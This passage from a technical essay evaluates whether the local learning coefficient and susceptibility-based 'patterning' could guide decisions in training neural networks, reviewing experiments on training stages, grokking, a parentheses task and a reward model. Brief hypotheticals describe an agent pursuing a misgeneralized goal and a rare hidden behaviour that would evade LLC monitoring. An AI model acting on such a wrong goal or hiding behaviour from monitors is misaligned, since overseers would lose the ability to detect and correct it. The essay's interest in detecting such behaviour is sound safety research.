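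Meeting a deadline would not be enough either. For example, the project on benchmark scores might produce a method that detects memorization from the geometry of the loss. That would be a real scientific result, but a developer can also check for memorization by rewriting the benchmark questions and seeing whether the score drops. The new method would change her decision only where rewriting fails, for instance because nobody can write new questions of the same difficulty.

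## Using the learning coefficient to time or adjust a training run

The most direct way to act on the LLC is to estimate it at checkpoints during training and respond when it changes. A developer might stop the run, save an extra copy of the model, examine it more closely, or change a setting such as the learning rate. Researchers have published LLC curves for several small networks, and the curves move when the networks change. Acting on a curve during a run is harder than explaining it afterwards, because the developer cannot see how the curve will continue.

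### What a stopping rule would need

A stopping rule specifies in advance which estimates of the learning coefficient will halt a training run. For example, a developer could decide to pause whenever the estimate falls at three checkpoints in a row. She would need five things before relying on such a rule.

1. A threshold fixed in advance. On a finished curve, it is easy to find a turning point near an event one already knows about.
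2. Detection before the behavior is established. Otherwise she could simply have observed the behavior.
3. A known false-alarm rate, meaning how often the rule would halt a harmless run.
4. A sampling cost per checkpoint that she can afford.
5. Knowledge of which ability the change signals. Most abilities that appear in training are ones she wants, and a rule that halts the run for all of them would be useless.

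Even a low false-alarm rate per checkpoint adds up over a training run. If each checkpoint has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless run with 100 checkpoints has a 63% chance of at least one. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a rate of about one in 2,000 per checkpoint. Measuring the false-alarm rate also takes many runs. A rule that raises no false alarms in five harmless runs could still, at 95% confidence, halt up to 45% of harmless runs.

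The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what the developer does in response to an alarm. Saving an extra checkpoint uses only storage, so a developer can tolerate many false alarms if that is all they trigger. A developer needs much better evidence to abandon an expensive run.

### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known LLC curve in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, later retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in ordinary text. They estimated the LLC at checkpoints over 50,000 training steps and divided training into five stages, with a boundary wherever the curve leveled off.

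| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
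| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The last column comes from tests separate from the LLC. At the end of LM1, for instance, the network's predictions were close to the best possible from the current token alone. Deleting the network's information about token positions made almost no difference up to that point but hurt its predictions afterwards. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. This lets the network complete a rare surname from its first fragment if the name has already appeared in the text. It is a simple form of in-context learning, the ability to improve at a task using only the text in the prompt.

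Hoogland and colleagues trained the network with five random seeds and found the first four stages in every run. In three of the runs, the last stage split further.

Hoogland and colleagues' method for finding the boundaries could not run live without changes. They fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and looked for points where its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. The result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice of time scale and how small a slope counts as zero. A developer could set all of these before a run, but the smoothed curve at step 8,500 also depends on estimates from later steps, which she would not have yet. Tuning the sampler raises a similar problem. In a second experiment, on regression problems, they chose the sampler's settings using the final checkpoints and then checked them on earlier ones,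 because settings that work at the end of training can make the estimates diverge near the beginning.

Timing is also a problem because the LLC levels off when a structure has finished forming. A developer who waited for the plateau at step 17,000 would find the induction heads already in place. The small dip during LM3 may be a better warning because it comes just before the heads appear, and a developer who had seen it in one run could watch for it in the next. However, the dip is only 1.57, after a rise of almost 49, and Hoogland and colleagues are not sure what causes it. They also compared the heads' weights directly and found that the heads that later form the induction circuit begin to work together during LM2, before any measurable change in the network's outputs or attention patterns. That comparison gives an earlier warning than the dip to a developer who knows which heads to watch.

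Each LLC estimate took 20 sampling runs of 200 steps, or 4,000 steps. A dozen estimates take almost as many steps as the training run itself, and the full curve took about 200 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics chip. For the additional seeds, the researchers used fewer sampling runs and needed only about two hours of time on TPUs (Google's AI chips) per training run. Each estimate should also take a smaller share of the compute in longer runs, since 4,000 steps are only 0.4% of a million-step run. Keeping the compute manageable is probably the easiest of the five requirements to meet.

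A boundary between training stages may help time an intervention even if it comes too late to serve as an alarm. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) derives a prediction that the influence of training data on a model rises and falls during training and peaks at the transitions between stages. If this is right, changing the data near a transition has the largest effect. A developer could locate the transitions in a pilot run and schedule the change in the main run. This works only if both runs have the same stages at predictable times. Hoogland and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their stages carry over to other architectures, datasets or training settings.

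### A stage in which the network got worse

The regression experiment is more relevant to safety. Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to solve linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. The network learned to do this between steps 1,000 and 40,000, and the LLC rose by 149. Over the next 280,000 steps, the loss improved by only 0.12 while the LLC fell by about 56. The network got worse at problems with unusually large inputs during this period, although it kept improving on typical ones.

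Someone watching only the loss would have seen slow progress. A developer who also tracked the LLC would have seen it fall, and might have discovered by investigating that the model had become less robust. This is the paper's best example of a change that the loss curve hides. The likely mechanism is that many weights in the final layers collapse to zero, after which the output depends on only a few internal dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this collapse explains part of the fall in the LLC, since the network stops responding to changes in many of its parameters.

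They also compared the LLC with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures curvature. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues revealed only one of the four boundaries in this experiment. The loss curve clearly shows two, so the LLC gave a developer two more. The last stage is less certain because the LLC rose by only 3.56 in it, while the standard deviation across sampling seeds, averaged over training, was 4.2.

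### A general method that fades

If a desirable solution is only temporary, stopping training at the right time could preserve it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Their networks, which had 2.65 million parameters, first learned a general method for regression and later switched to memorized problems. Timaeus described this experiment in its review of 2024.

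The switch occurred in networks trained on 16 to 128 distinct problems. Their error on new problems fell towards that of the general method, then rose again as they specialized. Networks trained on 362 or more problems kept the general method until the end of training.

The best time to stop training is when error on new problems is lowest. Carroll and colleagues found that point by testing each checkpoint on new problems. They estimated the LLC only for fully trained networks, to explain afterwards why training switched from the general method to memorizing. The LLC of the memorizing networks rose with the number of problems and overtook that of the general method at about the point where the general method became temporary, which fits the free energy account.

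The theory predicts the order of events here but not when the switch happens. In principle, the free energy formula could forecast the timing too, but a developer would have to know the loss and λ of both solutions before the second one appeared, and would have to convert samples into training steps. The Bayesian account also implies that the memorizing solution should always take over eventually, since it is slightly more accurate, but this did not happen in the networks with 362 or more problems. Carroll and colleagues do not know whether these networks needed longer training, lacked the capacity to memorize so many problems, or behaved differently from a Bayesian learner.

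### Grokking and the choice of learning rate

In grokking, a network memorizes its training data first and generalizes later. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* describes this as a move between two regions, or basins, that both fit the training data almost perfectly. The memorizing basin has a higher LLC than the generalizing one. The theory predicts which basin a Bayesian learner prefers, but the time of the move depends on SGD, so the researchers studied the timing by experiment.

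In one experiment, small networks were trained to add numbers modulo 53 using 40% of the 2,809 possible sums, with results averaged over 100 seeds. Training accuracy was close to perfect almost immediately. The local learning coefficient (LLC), estimated using only training data, peaked before accuracy on the unseen sums jumped, then declined as that accuracy rose.

A developer could use this to decide whether to continue a training run. If a network has perfect training accuracy but poor validation accuracy (accuracy on examples held out from training), the run looks like a failure, and she might reasonably end it. A falling LLC would be a reason to keep training. The researchers did not test such a rule. A test would need to include both runs that eventually generalize and runs that never do, and check whether the LLC falls only in the first group.

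An estimate of the Hessian's trace, which measures average curvature, might work equally well as a signal and takes less compute. The researchers tracked this too. It peaked before the jump in accuracy, just as the LLC did, and the two curves stayed close together until grokking was over. The LLC then fell further while the curvature rose, but by then it was too late for the difference to help anyone decide whether to wait for grokking.

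The claim that the generalizing solution is simpler rests on the estimated LLC curves, and the mathematics offers it less support. The researchers derived formulas for the LLC of both solutions. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, as in the main experiment, these give at most 27,136 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the generalizing one, if every hidden unit does distinct work. Taken at face value, these figures make the memorizing solution simpler. However, they are not directly comparable, because the first treats the hidden layer as frozen and the second does not, and a trained network may use far fewer distinct units.

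The study's learning-rate results are the closest it comes to advice about a training setting. The researchers defined grokking severity as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over a run. Higher learning rates gave lower severity and a lower peak LLC. This suggests that larger steps keep the network out of the most complex memorizing regions, but the researchers call the connection interpretive and do not derive it from the theory. They do not recommend a learning rate, and a developer choosing one could compare the accuracies directly, without estimating the LLC. Minimizing the severity score alone would be unreliable, because the score is zero for any run that never generalizes.

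These experiments show that a rise or fall in the LLC can accompany either a desirable or an undesirable change in a network. The LLC rose when the regression network became able to learn from the prompt, but the memorizing solution in Carroll and colleagues' networks also has a higher LLC than the general method it replaced. A falling LLC accompanied better generalization in grokking and a loss of robustness in the regression experiment. Stopping training when the LLC fell would have interrupted grokking just as the network began to generalize.

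### From predictions to goals

All of these networks learned to predict, but many safety concerns, particularly goal misgeneralization, are about systems that act. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Suppose an agent is trained to reach a coin that is always in the top right corner. It may have learned to go to the coin or to go to the corner, and nobody can tell which until the coin moves.

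*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall between the reward an agent collects and the most it could have collected. The researchers prove that the LLC of the regret function governs which policies (rules for choosing actions) a generalized posterior concentrates on. They then trained an agent in a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares. As the theory predicts, the agent moved from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. The curves for regret and the LLC formed "opposing staircases", with regret dropping sharply as the LLC rose.

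When regret and the LLC change together, a developer can already see the transition in the regret curve. The LLC would be more useful when regret stays flat. An agent that goes to the coin and an agent that goes to the corner have the same regret as long as the coin is in the corner. If going to the corner has a lower LLC, the theory predicts that the posterior will favor it, and a switch from one policy to the other could appear only in the LLC. Testing this would require training agents until some of them adopted the wrong goal, recording the LLC throughout, and only then moving the coin. The staircases show that the measurement works for policies, which such an experiment requires.

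### Compressing larger models

A developer can also use an LLC estimate after training, for example to decide how far to compress a model. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) studies this question using models from Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints from throughout training. The largest model in the study has 6.9 billion parameters, more than 2,000 times as many as Hoogland and colleagues' language model.

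The minimum description length principle links compression to the LLC. It measures a model by the length of the message needed to transmit the data with the model's help. The first part of the message gives the parameters to some chosen precision, and the second gives whatever the model fails to predict. Rounding the parameters more coarsely shortens the first part and lengthens the second. Urdshals extends the principle to singular models and proves that a two-part code exists whose excess length, for large datasets, depends on the LLC. The reason is the λ log n penalty in the free energy formula, which for a million examples is about 199 bits when λ = 10 and 279 bits when λ = 14.

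This does not yet give a developer a compression setting, because a storage budget depends on the absolute LLC value, and Murfet warns that absolute values in language models are most likely wrong. Estimates might still rank models by how well they tolerate compression. But a developer can find that out by storing the parameters with fewer bits and measuring the loss, which she would have to do anyway before releasing the compressed model.

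Theft is different because a defender cannot try every compression method a thief might invent. To restrict outgoing data safely, the defender needs a proven lower bound on how much data a thief must send out, even for a slightly damaged copy. A proof that a code of a certain length exists gives only an upper bound.

### Whether ordinary tests would give the same warning

None of the three groups that studied language-model stages, fading solutions and grokking chose a rule in advance and applied it to a new run. The gridworld experiment also tested a prediction of the theory, not a rule for acting on it. Measured against the five requirements, the first three look like this:

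| Requirement | Language-model stages | Fading general method | Grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | No | No | No |
| Detection before the behavior | Possibly, from the dip before induction heads | No, LLC estimates only after training | Possibly, from the peak before the jump in accuracy |
| Known false-alarm rate | No | No | No |
| Sampling steps per estimate | 4,000 | Not applicable during training | 2,100 |
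| How researchers identified the ability | Separate tests of outputs and attention heads | Error on new problems | Accuracy on unseen sums |

In every column, an ordinary test identified the ability. These tests also take little compute. In the grokking experiment, checking the unseen sums means running the network once on fewer than 1,700 examples. Estimating the LLC at all 1,000 checkpoints would take about 2.1 million sampling steps, more than twice the number of steps in the training run. An ordinary test is therefore the better choice for anyone who already knows what to test for.

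Proponents reply that someone has to think of the test first. Hoogland and colleagues therefore call the LLC an "unsupervised" alternative to measures designed for a particular ability. On this view, a developer can use the LLC to decide when to examine a model and ordinary tests to understand what she finds. The regression network supports this argument, since few people would think to test it on very large inputs without some reason to suspect a problem.

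How useful this is depends on which changes the LLC misses and how often it gives false alarms. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to produce visible plateaus. A hidden behavior that affects one prompt in a million would barely change the average loss, so it could easily leave the LLC curve unchanged. Three of their five language-model runs also showed extra stages. These may reflect an ability that no test captured, or they may be noise, which is high late in training.

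There are alternatives to the LLC as an unsupervised signal. Carroll and colleagues recorded their networks' answers to 512 fixed problems throughout training and applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data. One of the two leading directions corresponded to the difference between the general method and memorization, although the analysis used no information about either. Recording answers requires no sampling, unlike estimating the LLC. However, their analysis combined the finished trajectories of many networks, so it would also need changes before anyone could use it during training.

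In a fair test, the people reading the curves would not know which networks had acquired an unwanted behavior. One team could fix the rules in advance and train a set of networks, some of which acquire the behavior partway through. A second team would see only the LLC estimates, and a third would use the same amount of compute on general-purpose tests and recorded answers. The LLC would be worth including in a developer's monitoring if the second team flagged the affected runs earlier, or with fewer false alarms, than the third.

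## Choosing training data to steer what a network learns

An LLC curve can suggest when to examine a training run, but it doesn't show what to change. In January 2026, Wang and Murfet published a method meant to identify such changes, called patterning, which Hoogland had described as a goal in his 2025 talk. They call it the dual of interpretability because it is used to find data that would make a network learn something else, whereas interpretability is used to study what the network has learned from its data.

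### A susceptibility is a rate of change

As in Hoogland's formula, let ⟨φ⟩ be the posterior average of an observable φ. Now mix a little of another data source, q′, into the training distribution q:

q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′

At h = 0.01, one example in a hundred comes from the new source. The source can also be a single training example, in which case raising h gives that example more weight. A change in h alters the loss, which alters the posterior and therefore ⟨φ⟩. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility as the rate of that change at the original data:

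χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, taken at h = 0

Here n is the number of examples and β is the inverse temperature, and dividing by their product only sets the scale. A positive χ means that more of this data raises φ, which means worse performance if φ is a loss.

An identity from statistical physics removes the need to sample a new posterior for every possible change. Without it, a researcher applying the definition to 100,000 training examples would have to sample 100,000 slightly different posteriors and compare each with the original.

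### Why the derivative equals minus a covariance

Let ΔL(w) be the loss of a parameter setting w on the new source minus its loss on the original data. Mixing in a fraction h of the new source adds h·ΔL(w) to the loss, which multiplies the posterior weight of w by exp(−nβ·h·ΔL(w)). Settings that do worse than average on the new data lose weight, and settings that do better gain it. If the losing settings also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ falls. Differentiating the average, including the rescaling that makes the weights add up to one, gives

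χ = −(⟨φ·ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩·⟨ΔL⟩) = −Cov[φ, ΔL]

Everything on the right refers to the original posterior.

For example, suppose a posterior has only two settings, A and B, with equal weight, and φ is 0.5 at A and 0.3 at B, so ⟨φ⟩ = 0.4. On some training example, A's loss is 0.1 above its average loss and B's is 0.1 below its own. The covariance between φ and this loss difference is (0.05 − 0.03)/2 = 0.01, so χ = −0.01. With nβ = 100 and h = 0.01, the predicted change in ⟨φ⟩ is 100 × (−0.01) × 0.01 = −0.01. The exact change, found by reweighting the two settings, is −0.00997.

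Without retraining the network, a researcher draws one set of SGLD samples around it, records φ and the loss on every training example at each sample, and computes one covariance per example. These per-example values average to zero over the training distribution, and a weighted average of them gives the susceptibility for any other change to the data. The definition uses the population loss, but the samples come from a posterior based on a finite dataset. Elliott and Murfet (2026) prove in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* that the estimates converge to the correct values as the dataset grows.

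Physicists use the same identity to study materials they cannot take apart. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) simulate a magnet as a 20 by 20 grid of spins, each pointing up or down and tending to agree with its neighbors. A wall with one small gap divides the grid in half. They pick a spin on the left and compute its covariance with the total of each half. At moderate temperatures, the covariance with the left half can be 25 or more times larger, so someone who has never seen the grid could infer that the wall is there. Close to the temperature at which the whole magnet lines up, the ratio drops towards one and the covariances no longer reveal the wall. What a susceptibility reveals therefore depends on the temperature, which researchers must also choose when they sample a network.

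For a neural network, Baker and colleagues choose an observable φ that isolates one component, such as an attention head. It is the rise in loss as that component's parameters vary while all others stay at their trained values. If all parameters may vary, nβ times the average of φ is the LLC estimate, so Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility of such an observable as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. They also found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and its loss, so susceptibility does more than identify tokens the network predicts poorly.

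### Running the measurement backwards

With several observables and many training examples, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ, with one row per observable and one column per example. Write dh for a list of small weight changes, one per example, and dμ for the resulting changes in the observables. Leaving out the factor nβ, as Wang and Murfet do, the relation is

dμ = χ dh

Patterning fixes dμ and solves for dh. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many different weight changes have the same predicted effect. Wang and Murfet choose the one with the smallest sum of squares, which the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse χ† supplies:

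dh = χ† dμ

The singular value decomposition shows how this inversion works by splitting the matrix into modes. Each mode has a strength and pairs a pattern of weight changes (its data pattern) with a pattern of responses. Changing the weights along one mode's data pattern moves the observables only along that mode's response pattern. To reach a target, one writes it as a mixture of response patterns, replaces each with its data pattern, and divides each by its mode's strength.

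No change in the weights can reach a target that lies outside all the response patterns. If a target relies on a weak mode, this recipe divides by a small strength, which requires a large change in the data and magnifies any measurement error. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) repeats a related warning from Elliott and Murfet that a good estimate of χ does not guarantee a good estimate of χ†. A standard correction keeps the inverse from becoming very large along weak modes, but Wang and colleagues did not use it.

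### An example with three training samples

Suppose a network could end up with either of two solutions, which I label N and EQ after the experiment below, and that the observables track the complexity of each. For three training samples, the measured susceptibilities are

χ^N = (2, 0, 1)

χ^EQ = (0, 2, 1)

Increasing the weight on the first sample makes N more complex, increasing it on the second makes EQ more complex, and increasing it on the third affects both equally. The goal is to lower the first observable by a small amount ε and raise the second by ε.

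When the rows are independent, the pseudo-inverse is χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹. The matrix χχᵀ contains the products of the rows with themselves and each other. Each row has squared length 5, and their product is 1, so

χχᵀ = [5, 1; 1, 5], with inverse (1/24)·[5, −1; −1, 5]

Applying the inverse to the target (−ε, ε) gives (−ε/4, ε/4). Multiplying by χᵀ means subtracting ε/4 times the first row and adding ε/4 times the second:

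dh = (ε/4)·(−2, 2, 0) = (−ε/2, ε/2, 0)

The first sample loses weight, the second gains the same amount, and the third is unchanged. Multiplying back confirms that the first observable changes by 2 × (−ε/2) = −ε and the second by 2 × (ε/2) = ε.

The changes (0, ε, −ε) also hit the target, but their sum of squares is four times as large. One mode of the data raises the weight of all three samples together and makes both solutions more complex. The other mode moves weight from the first sample to the second, and it alone matches the target.

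The result is proportional to χ^EQ − χ^N, which Wang and Murfet call the susceptibility gap. They derive this shortcut for rows that have equal length and are orthogonal, meaning their product is zero. The rows in the example have equal length but a product of 1, which shows that equal length is enough. When the lengths are unequal, the gap is only a starting point.

### Strengthening and suppressing a circuit

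Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on the 3-million-parameter language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages of training. They targeted its induction circuit, in which first-layer heads that track earlier tokens feed the induction heads in the second layer.

The model has 16 attention heads, so each token gets 16 susceptibilities. Baker and colleagues had found that the second-strongest pattern in these numbers links the induction circuit to repeated sequences in the data. This pattern accounts for about 2% of the variance in the original model, compared with 96% for the strongest. It reflects a balance between induction heads, which promote the repeated token, and other parts of the model, which suppress it.

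Since the target coincides with a single mode, the formula only changes the weights along that mode's data pattern. Wang and Murfet scored each training token on the pattern and multiplied the loss on the relevant tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models at each setting. Tokens on the opposite side of the pattern kept their normal weight, although the formula would change them too.

At a weight of 0, the induction circuit hardly formed. At 2 and 4, it formed earlier than normal and ended up stronger. Models trained at normal weight typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those at a weight of 4 often had three. The size of the susceptibilities for repeated sequences followed a similar pattern, ending about ten times smaller at a weight of 0 than at normal weight.

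Changing the weights raised the loss on the original data, most of all at a weight of 0, as one would expect when repeated sequences are common. Suppressing the circuit also altered the model's susceptibilities for other patterns, including word endings and numbers.

The method also required a lot of computation. Wang and Murfet estimate that measuring enough susceptibilities took 7.7 billion forward passes (runs of the network on one sample), about 500 times as many as training the model. They saved some computation by measuring tokens for only about 4,000 training steps and reusing them for up to 20,000. They expect the ratio to improve with scale, because the computation needed for efficient training grows with the square of model size, while that needed to measure one checkpoint grows in proportion to model size. They also suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities. They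 tested neither idea in this experiment.

The experiment supports the claim that this direction in the data has a causal effect on the circuit. If removing the tokens had left the induction heads intact, that would have cast serious doubt on the whole approach. But a model can be expected not to learn copying when the clearest examples of copying don't count towards its loss. Someone who knew about induction heads could search the text for repeated sequences and reweight those directly. The four settings don't include that comparison or a control that reweights an equal number of random tokens, so they can't show how much the susceptibilities added.

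Two cruder checks, which did not use susceptibilities to choose the data, gave compatible results. In one, Wang and Murfet replaced long runs of spaces in the training text with single spaces. Such runs had formed a distinct cluster in a map of the susceptibilities, and the cluster lost its shape after the change. In the other, they turned many closing curly brackets into long runs of brackets, and these formed a new cluster. In both cases, changing the data visibly changed the susceptibilities, which patterning requires.

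### Two rules that fit the same data

The second experiment is closer to the problem that motivated patterning, in which a network can satisfy its training data in more than one way. The task comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). A small transformer must classify strings of opening and closing parentheses as correctly formed or not. One possible rule, Nested, accepts a string only if every closing parenthesis matches an earlier opening one and none are left open. The other, Equal-Count, accepts any string with as many closing as opening parentheses, in any order.

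Both rules accept (()()) and reject (((. They disagree on ))((, which has equal counts but is badly nested. The training set leaves out every string on which they disagree, so a network can score perfectly in training with either rule. The excluded strings serve as an out-of-distribution test, which uses a kind of input absent from training. The correct answer to all of them is "no", so a network that learned Nested scores close to 1 and one that learned Equal-Count scores close to 0.

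Both solutions have zero training loss, and at equal loss the posterior gives more weight to the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet therefore used each solution's LLC as an observable. Lowering Nested's LLC and raising Equal-Count's favors Nested, as in the three-sample example.

They proceeded as follows.

1. They took 30 networks from the earlier study with a wide range of out-of-distribution scores, and measured the susceptibility of each network to 1,024 training strings.
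2. They averaged the results over the three highest-scoring networks, standing in for Nested, and over the three lowest-scoring, standing in for Equal-Count.
3. They looked at the strings with the largest gap between the two averages and tried to describe them.
4. They wrote rules to generate more strings of each kind, added these to the training data in place of other incorrect strings, and trained new networks.

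The third step required human judgment. One easily described group contained strings that are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, like (()))). Wang and Murfet call these strings "almost nested" and predicted that they would make Nested more complex. At the other extreme, the strings with the largest gaps showed no clear pattern, so Wang and Murfet used a group that was nearly as extreme but easier to understand. These "almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than the other and tend to close before they open, like ))()(). Wang and Murfet predicted that these strings would make Equal-Count more complex.

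Wang and Murfet checked the predictions by estimating the LLC of 15 existing networks on each new dataset. They then trained 100 new networks on each of the three datasets, using ten random seeds and ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | Raise it for Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
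| With "almost equal" strings | Raise it for Equal-Count | Fell for both, and much more for Nested | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With the "almost equal" strings, more networks than before learned Nested, but the shift was smaller. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to adding rarer strings having a larger effect. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are "almost nested" and 3,700 are "almost equal".

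Both rules classify all the added strings correctly, so the strings don't obviously favor either rule. Adding them still changed how networks treated inputs they had never seen, which makes this a stronger result than the one with the induction circuit.

### Where the small-change prediction failed

The "almost equal" data moved the networks in the intended direction, but not by the planned mechanism. The log-odds between the solutions depend on the difference between their coefficients, so different changes to the coefficients can produce the same shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ starts at 14 for Nested and 10 for Equal-Count. The plan was to raise Equal-Count to, say, 12, which would cut Nested's disadvantage from 4 to 2. Instead, both coefficients fell, roughly as if Nested had dropped to 10 and Equal-Count to 8. This also cuts the disadvantage to 2, but Equal-Count's coefficient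 fell when it was predicted to rise.

Wang and Murfet suggest that they changed the data too much for the approximation to hold. A susceptibility is a slope at the original data, and their new datasets were not close to it. For the "almost nested" dataset, they replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 incorrect strings. For the "almost equal" dataset, they removed 67,100 incorrect strings and added four copies of each of 19,000 new ones.

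The posterior with two settings, A and B, is simple enough that we can compare the straight-line forecast with the exact answer for any h and see how the forecast fails.

| Share of new data (h) | Predicted change in ⟨φ⟩ | Actual change in ⟨φ⟩ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.076 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

At h = 0.5 the predicted average of φ is below zero, which is impossible because φ is at least 0.3 in both settings. The predicted direction of change is still right, as it always will be with only two settings. In a real network, though, the slope can change sign as the data change, and then the predicted direction is wrong too.

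The mismatch may have another cause, which would matter even for small changes. The observable in the formula is the rise in the *original* loss, averaged over the new posterior, but Wang and Murfet checked their predictions by estimating the LLC with the loss on the *new* data. These quantities can change differently. For example, if a model has a single parameter w with loss w², and the new data make the loss (1 + h)w², then the average of nβw² falls from 1/2 to 1/(2(1 + h)), so the susceptibility is negative. But the LLC is still 1/2, because the loss is still quadratic in w. Part of the mismatch could therefore come from treating the susceptibility as the slope of the LLC, which it only approximates.

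The obvious remedy for large changes is to take small steps and measure again after each. Hitchcock and colleagues already estimate susceptibilities at data distributions other than the one used in training, so measurement is not limited to h = 0. Wang and Murfet plan an "online" version of patterning that would adjust the data during training as structures appear. In their experiments so far, they measured trained networks and chose all the new data before retraining began. For the language model, mapping the susceptibilities of one checkpoint took about three times as much compute as training the model, so frequent measurement would need a more efficient method.

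Changes to the training data may have to be made in the smallest steps near transitions, where control is most valuable. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) reports, for three kinds of singular model, that a related susceptibility peaks near transitions, where the posterior fluctuates between competing configurations. A small change has a large effect there, but the posterior can also settle quickly on one configuration, after which the slope measured earlier no longer predicts the effect of further changes.

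The same limit applies to larger networks. When Wang and colleagues later applied patterning to a reward model, they calculated that their changes were also far larger than the small ones the formula assumes. They treat the formula only as a guide to direction, and regard its success with such large changes as an empirical finding that the theory does not guarantee.

### An answer to "what then?"

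The parentheses experiment bears directly on the skeptics' doubt because researchers targeted the LLC itself. In Järviniemi's dialogue, Alice could see that a change in the LLC might be real, but she couldn't see what anyone would do about it. In the parentheses experiment, researchers asked which data would change the LLC of each solution, chose data accordingly, and changed which solution networks learned. A different measurement would have led them to choose different data. The induction experiment provides less evidence about the LLC, since it targeted a pattern of responses across attention heads.

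The result is also some evidence that SGD and the posterior favor the same solutions. In both modified datasets, the measured difference in LLC shifted in favor of the rule that more networks later learned. However, with only two datasets, both directions would match by chance one time in four.

The theory is worse at predicting how often networks learn each rule. To leading order, the odds between two solutions with equal loss are n, the number of training examples, raised to the difference in their coefficients. The training set had 200,000 strings, so a difference of 1 means odds of 200,000 to one, and a Bayesian learner would almost never pick the less favored rule. Yet on the original data, most networks learned Equal-Count and a substantial minority learned something closer to Nested. Either the coefficients were almost identical or SGD doesn't reach solutions in the proportions that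 the posterior implies. A developer could use the LLC to guess which way a change in data will push training, but it can't be relied on to predict how often training will succeed.

It is also unclear how much the measurement was needed. In an "almost nested" string like (())), the order is fine until the very end, so checking the order barely helps to spot the error. In an "almost equal" string like ))()(), the order is wrong from the first symbol and the count is off by only two. Someone who knew both rules might have guessed that the first kind would encourage counting and the second attention to order. The experiment had no group of networks trained on strings chosen by such guesses, which would have tested whether the measurement was needed.

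### What small tasks can and cannot establish

Toy tasks are good for finding out whether a method fails. In the parentheses task, the researchers knew both solutions, could tell which one a network had learned, and could train 100 networks per dataset. They also measured the intermediate step, the change in LLC, and found that one intervention had worked differently from the plan. From the final accuracy alone, they would have counted it as a straightforward success. The same check isn't possible on a frontier model, because nobody can retrain one 100 times.

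The situations that worry safety researchers lack what made this task informative. To find the right data, Wang and Murfet needed networks that had learned each rule, and they identified those networks with a test on which the rules disagree. A developer with such a test has simpler options. She could add some of the disputed examples to the training data with the correct label, or she could train several networks and keep the best. The best of the original 30 networks had an accuracy of 0.915, well above the average of 0.497 that patterning achieved. Both options require a test that someone knows how to write, and the second also requires a developer who can afford more than one training run.

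The desired behavior was also easy to specify. Wang and Murfet hope to use patterning against structures such as power-seeking, for example by requiring that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data. That would first require finding data that capture deception and an observable that reflects it. Wang and Murfet describe these uses as prospective and say the link between their observables and safety-relevant behavior needs more study.

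A developer is more likely to have one network that she dislikes and no example of the one she wants. She could measure susceptibilities at the bad solution and choose data that make it more complex, but she would not know how those data affect the alternatives. In the three-sample example, suppose she knows only the row for EQ, (0, 2, 1). The smallest change that raises EQ's complexity by ε is (ε/5)·(0, 2, 1). This raises N's complexity by only ε/5, so the balance still shifts towards N. If the row for N had been (0, 3, 1), the same change would have raised N's complexity by 7ε/5, more than EQ's, and pushed training towards EQ, the solution she wanted to avoid.

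## Removing style bias from a 9-billion-parameter reward model

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published *Patterning in Practice*, the first paper to apply patterning to a practical problem. They reweighted a reward model's training data to make its scores depend less on an answer's length and formatting. The model had 9 billion parameters, about 3,000 times as many as the language model in the induction experiment.

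### Preference pairs and the bias toward long answers

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers train it on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. If r⁺ is the score of the chosen answer and r⁻ the score of the rejected one, the loss on the pair is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

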